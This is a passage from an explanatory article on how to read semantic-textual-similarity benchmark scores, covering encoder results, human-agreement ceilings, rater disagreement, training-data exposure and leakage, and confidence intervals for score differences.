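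Low cost is also a weaker argument for STS than it used to be. El Assadi and colleagues calculate that running their best encoder, with 7.6 billion parameters, on all 37 tasks costs about 11 cents in rented computing time.

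## How should a score near the top be read today?

In 2019, averaged BERT vectors scored 54.8 on the usual seven STS datasets. In a table that Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) published in *TextME*, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, an encoder with four billion parameters, averages 90.4. The newer average leaves out SICK. On the six datasets that both tables cover, these are the Spearman correlations times 100:

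| Dataset | BERT, averaged | Sentence-BERT | Qwen3-Embedding-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS 2012 | 38.8 | 71.0 | 84.3 |
| STS 2013 | 58.0 | 76.5 | 93.2 |
| STS 2014 | 58.0 | 73.2 | 88.6 |
| STS 2015 | 63.2 | 79.1 | 92.3 |
| STS 2016 | 61.1 | 74.3 | 92.1 |
| STS-B | 46.4 | 77.0 | 91.9 |
| Average | 54.2 | 75.2 | 90.4 |

Using BERT as the baseline makes progress look larger than it is, because averaged GloVe vectors already scored 62.6 on the same six benchmarks. Measured from the GloVe score, encoders have covered about three quarters of the distance to 100.

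Larger language models alone don't explain the rise. *DySem* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that averaging the internal vectors of Qwen3-8B, a language model with no similarity training, scored 38.8 on the usual seven datasets, well below BERT. Prompting the model to sum up each sentence in one word and taking the vector at the end of the prompt gave 68.9. The paper's own method, which translates each sentence into several languages and compares only the dimensions active in every version, reached 80.5. Training on similar and dissimilar texts probably accounts for most of the remaining gap to 90.

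### The current leaders

In the 2026 comparison by El Assadi and colleagues, the top three encoders on STS were within 0.3 points of each other: Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 88.8, Octen-8B 88.7 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B 88.5. Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 90.4 in the result reported above. Its score is lower here because the average covers ten datasets, including a biomedical one and two multilingual ones, and uses only part of each.

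Several of the top-scoring models are also closely related. For example, *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) names Octen-Embedding-8B as the most robust choice for English STS, and Octen is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

Version 2 of MTEB's English benchmark averages yet another set of STS datasets. The nine listed in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) include SICK but not STS 2016. The leaderboard ranks encoders on all 41 tasks, not just STS. According to the software vendor Future AGI, ingot-8b-r3 ranked first on October 14, 2026, with a mean of 75.98, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked fifth with 75.23. Some developers now compete mainly on search. In *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, Oldridge (2026) reports leading results on RTEB, a retrieval benchmark, as of November 30.

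MRPC and QQP are now largely absent from these comparisons. Neither is among the 37 tasks that El Assadi and colleagues used, so the best-known scores on both still come from GLUE.

### How high can a score go?

The human scores contain errors, so even a perfect system could not reach 100. Suppose each rating is the pair's true score plus a random error. Let T be the variance of the true scores and E the variance of the errors. Two raters then correlate at

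$$r = \frac{T}{T+E}$$

Averaging k ratings divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average, which is its expected correlation with the average of k other raters, is

$$R = \frac{T}{T+E/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula gives R, the reliability of the average rating. A perfect system would output the true scores, which have a correlation of √R with the average rating. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.7 and five raters score each pair, R is 3.5/3.8 = 0.92 and the ceiling is √0.92 = 0.96.

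The same assumptions predict how well people would do if they took the test:

| Compared with the average of the five original ratings | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One new rater | 0.80 |
| Average of two new raters | 0.87 |
| Average of five new raters | 0.92 |
| The true scores | 0.96 |

Real measurements fit this table fairly well. Nangia and Bowman had five crowd workers rate each of up to 500 STS-B test pairs, and their average correlated at 0.927 with the official scores. If the new workers were as reliable as the original ones, that implies a single-rater agreement of 0.72 and a ceiling of 0.96.

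For *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) had two annotators rate 30 to 50 pairs from each of four English STS datasets. The annotators' agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, which would put the ceiling for scores against a five-rater average between 0.93 and 0.97. People scored 83.1 against the official ratings and the best encoder scored 88.5.

A model that beats one rater at predicting a panel's average has not necessarily understood the sentences better than the rater did. A person's ratings contain random errors, while a model trained on many people's judgments can come closer to their average. El Assadi and colleagues suspect that models beat people by reproducing the quirks of the labels. That may be true for some datasets, but individual raters' random errors can be enough to explain a model's lead over them. On STS-B, Qwen3-Embedding-4B's Spearman correlation of 91.9 is close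 to the 92.6 of Nangia and Bowman's five-person average, and about four points below the estimated ceiling.

Humans still score much higher than encoders in some languages. On the Arabic STS pairs in *HUME*, the only annotator scored 67.5 and the best encoder scored 40.9.

The formula makes several assumptions:

- Raters make independent errors. If all five overlook the same swapped name, their agreement rises and the formula counts the mistake as part of the true score. The ceiling therefore limits how well a system can predict raters, and doesn't measure whether the raters are right.
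- Errors are equally large for every rater and every pair.
- The agreement figure comes from the same mix of pairs as the test. Removing the easy, unrelated pairs would lower both r and the ceiling.
- The correlation is Pearson's. For Spearman's, the result is only a rough guide.

The ceiling is also an average over many possible test sets, so a perfect system could score slightly above it on one of them.

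### When raters disagree about the meaning

The formula also assumes that each pair has one true score. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, argue that many pairs don't. They had 15 language-processing researchers rate some STS-B pairs again. For two headlines that differ only in "Supreme Court" and "SC", every rating was between 4.5 and 5. Ratings ranged from 0 to 3.5 for the man, the dog and the canoe, and from 0.5 to 4.5 for "Someone is grating a carrot" and "A woman is grating an orange food".

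Wang and colleagues then built USTS, a Chinese dataset of 14,951 pairs chosen to be difficult or ambiguous. Four trained annotators rated every pair. Another 15 annotators rated the 6,051 pairs (40%) where the standard deviation of the first four ratings was above 0.5.

Some of the disagreement was noise. On the disputed pairs, the standard deviation averaged 0.76 among the first four annotators but only 0.42 among the 15 new ones. We should expect such a drop when researchers select pairs for unusually high disagreement, because some of that disagreement is due to chance. But 0.42 is still higher than the roughly 0.3 that Wang and colleagues found when 19 people rated a sample of undisputed pairs.

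They also point out that disagreement persisted as they added raters. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because extra raters make an average more precise but don't bring individual ratings closer together, even if all the differences are random. The distribution of the ratings is more informative. In about 11% of a sample of 2,000 disputed pairs, the ratings formed a sizable second cluster. Random errors around one true score would normally produce a single cluster, although with 19 ratings a second one can appear by chance.

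If half of all readers would give a pair a 1 and the other half a 4, the average of many ratings is 2.5. Adding raters makes this average more reliable, so the calculated ceiling rises. But a system can approach the ceiling only by predicting the mix of opinions, because a score of either 1 or 4 would be 1.5 points off.

Wang and colleagues found that more than half of the errors of leading STS models were on pairs with low human agreement. A small gain for a system that already scores above 90 may therefore mean that it is better at predicting the average of conflicting opinions. The uncertainty of the models they tested was also a poor guide to which pairs were disputed, as its correlation with the spread of the human ratings was at most 0.24.

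### How models beat people on MRPC and QQP

For their GLUE baselines, Nangia and Bowman showed crowd workers short instructions and 20 examples for each task. They then took the majority vote of five workers for MRPC and QQP, and the average for STS-B. "BigBird" is their name for a version of BERT trained on several tasks at once:

| | MRPC, accuracy / F1 | QQP, accuracy / F1 | STS-B, Pearson / Spearman |
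|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 / 86.3 | 80.4 / 59.5 | 92.7 / 92.6 |
| BigBird (2019) | 88.2 / 91.1 | 89.6 / 72.7 | 89.5 / 89.0 |
| BERT, all training pairs | 85.4 / 89.3 | 89.3 / 72.1 | 87.6 / 86.5 |
| BERT, up to 5,000 pairs | 85.4 / 89.3 | 82.2 / 61.0 | 87.1 / 85.8 |
| BERT, 1,000 pairs | 78.5 / 84.3 | 77.8 / 55.8 | 83.6 / 82.3 |

Models outscored people on MRPC and QQP in 2019 but not on STS-B. Scoring may be one reason. MRPC and QQP have yes/no labels, so a new rater whose cut-off between "same" and "different" differs from the original raters' loses accuracy on every pair between the two cut-offs. On STS-B, new raters could rate every pair half a point lower than the original raters without lowering their own score.

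A model can learn the cut-off from examples, as BERT apparently did on MRPC. On QQP, it learns from the training pairs which differences between questions count, and perhaps also the pattern that Quora's choice of pairs created. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write concise instructions for QQP that matched its labels. BERT scored below the crowd workers on both MRPC and QQP when it had only 1,000 training pairs.

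They also looked at the pairs on which all five workers agreed. On those pairs, people led BERT on MRPC by 90.2% to 88.9%, and BERT's lead on QQP shrank from 8.9 points to 3.1. They take this as evidence that vague guidelines held people back. The evidence is modest, though, because choosing pairs on which people are unanimous favors people whatever held them back.

Human baselines of this kind are rough. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticizes those for SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, where one baseline came from majority votes on only 100 test items. A model that beats such a baseline is better than a few briefly trained workers at reproducing other workers' labels.

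### What has the encoder already seen?

Training an encoder on a dataset's published training split is legitimate, since the split exists for that purpose. The encoder has not been trained on the test answers, but it has learned the raters' habits and the kinds of sentences in the test. Its score is therefore not comparable with that of an encoder that was not trained on the dataset. Leaked test items are a more serious problem, because the model may have memorized the answers.

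The official STS-B training split includes pairs from the yearly STS test sets. A developer who trains on it can fairly report an STS-B test score, but can't present scores on the yearly sets as results on unseen pairs.

MTEB marks exposure with a "zero-shot score", which Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) define in *Maintaining MTEB*:

$$z = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

Here n<sub>total</sub> is the number of datasets in the benchmark and n<sub>train</sub> is the number the model trained on. For example, e5-mistral-7b-instruct has a score of 95% on the English benchmark, which means it trained on two of the 41 datasets.

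The score is too coarse for judging an STS result. An encoder trained on all nine STS datasets and none of the other 32 would still get 1 − 9/41 = 78%. The formula also leaves out closely related data, such as SNLI, which many encoders train on and which is the source of the 2017 STS captions.

The score depends on developers disclosing their training data, and the first version of the system discouraged them from doing so. By default, the leaderboard showed only models with a score of 100% or with unknown training data, so a model was hidden if its developer disclosed training on even one benchmark dataset. After complaints, the maintainers replaced the filter with more detailed information. Chung and colleagues report that the highest-ranked models on the older English leaderboard got their scores by training on benchmark tasks.

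No complete public record shows which leading encoders trained on QQP or STS data, and El Assadi, Chung and colleagues note that details of training data are often unavailable. The effects of training on this data can also pass from one model to another. Octen inherits whatever Qwen3-Embedding-8B learned. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) report that Google's model of that name trained on sentence-similarity pairs, among other data, and also learned to reproduce the vectors of a larger encoder, Gemini Embedding 2. If the larger encoder had trained on STS pairs, the smaller one could benefit without processing them.

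The best measurements of leakage come from question-answering and reasoning tests for language models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) measured a gain of about 19 percentage points in accuracy from deliberately training models on test items. A model trained only on the official training split showed no gain of this kind. Among 47 public models, correcting for leakage hardly changed the ranking (correlation 0.997), because most models had benefited about equally.

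*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, with only general training on text, can write out complete test questions and answers that are not in their prompt. It proposes counting every leaked item as wrong. STS has no right or wrong answers, so researchers would have to remove the leaked pairs and recompute the correlation. The STS test pairs have been public for about a decade, and many current encoders start from language models trained on web text, so some exposure is likely. How much it raises a cosine-based score is unknown.

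### How far do scores fall on new pairs?

Wang and colleagues tested models trained on the Chinese version of STS-B on their new USTS pairs. The table gives Spearman correlations:

| Model and training | STS-B | USTS, undisputed pairs | USTS, disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair classifier, trained on STS-B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Pair classifier, trained on the same dataset as the test | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
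| Sentence-BERT, no STS training | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Sentence-BERT, trained on STS-B | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Most of the 12 to 15 point drop in the first row comes from the pairs themselves rather than from their being unfamiliar, because training on the new data recovers only 3 to 5 points and an encoder with no STS training drops even further. Wang and colleagues chose many of the pairs because two existing models disagreed about their similarity, and others because they share most of their words but differ in meaning.

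The last two rows are also evidence that training on an official split teaches something general. This training raised Sentence-BERT's score by 6 points on STS-B and by 4 to 7 points on the new pairs. To measure the effect of exposure alone, researchers would need new pairs collected and rated in the same way as the old ones.

### What is a two-point lead worth?

Suppose one encoder scores 90 on the STS-B test set and another 88. The usual way to get a confidence interval for a correlation r is Fisher's transformation:

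$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For r = 0.90 and 1,379 pairs, z is 1.472 and the standard error is 0.027. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from 88.9 to 91.0. (For Spearman's correlation the interval is about a fifth wider.) Smaller sets are much less precise:

| Test set | Pairs | 95% interval around a score of 90 |
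|---|---|---|
| BIOSSES (biomedical sentences) | 100 | 85.5–93.2 |
| STS-B, forums only | 254 | 87.4–92.1 |
| STS-B, news only | 500 | 88.2–91.5 |
| STS-B, captions only | 625 | 88.4–91.4 |
| STS-B, all | 1,379 | 88.9–91.0 |

Both encoders score the same pairs, so an unusually hard selection of pairs lowers both correlations and affects the difference between them less. With separate tests of this size, the difference between 90 and 88 would be 2.5 standard errors. With the same pairs, it is more than five if the encoders' cosines correlate with each other at 0.95, while a half-point lead would be only about 1.4. A researcher who has both encoders' outputs can check this with a paired bootstrap, which means drawing 1,379 pairs at random with replacement, computing both correlations, recording the difference, and repeating thousands of times.

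**A two-point lead on the full STS-B test set is unlikely to be due to the choice of test pairs, but its cause may still be irrelevant to the user.** The same model can score differently from one training run to the next. Over ten runs, Reimers and Gurevych found a standard deviation of 0.19 points for Sentence-BERT trained on STS-B, but 0.76 for the BERT pair classifier, so two runs of that classifier would often differ by a point. Differences in evaluation code or an adjustment such as whitening can also produce a two-point lead.

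The next check is the score within each genre, because a lead on the pooled test set may come entirely from captions or appear in none of the genres. The forum genre has only 254 pairs, so a small difference there could easily be due to chance.

The next thing to check is the training data. If the leading encoder trained on STS-B and the other didn't, the ranking could reverse on other text, because a two-point lead is smaller than the six points that such training gave Sentence-BERT in the Chinese test. The list of training datasets is more useful here than the zero-shot percentage, and it should include the datasets used to train any earlier model the encoder was built from.

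A buyer can also test both encoders on pairs from the intended application. If the encoders agree with each other as closely as in the example above, about 360 rated pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between scores of 88 and 90.
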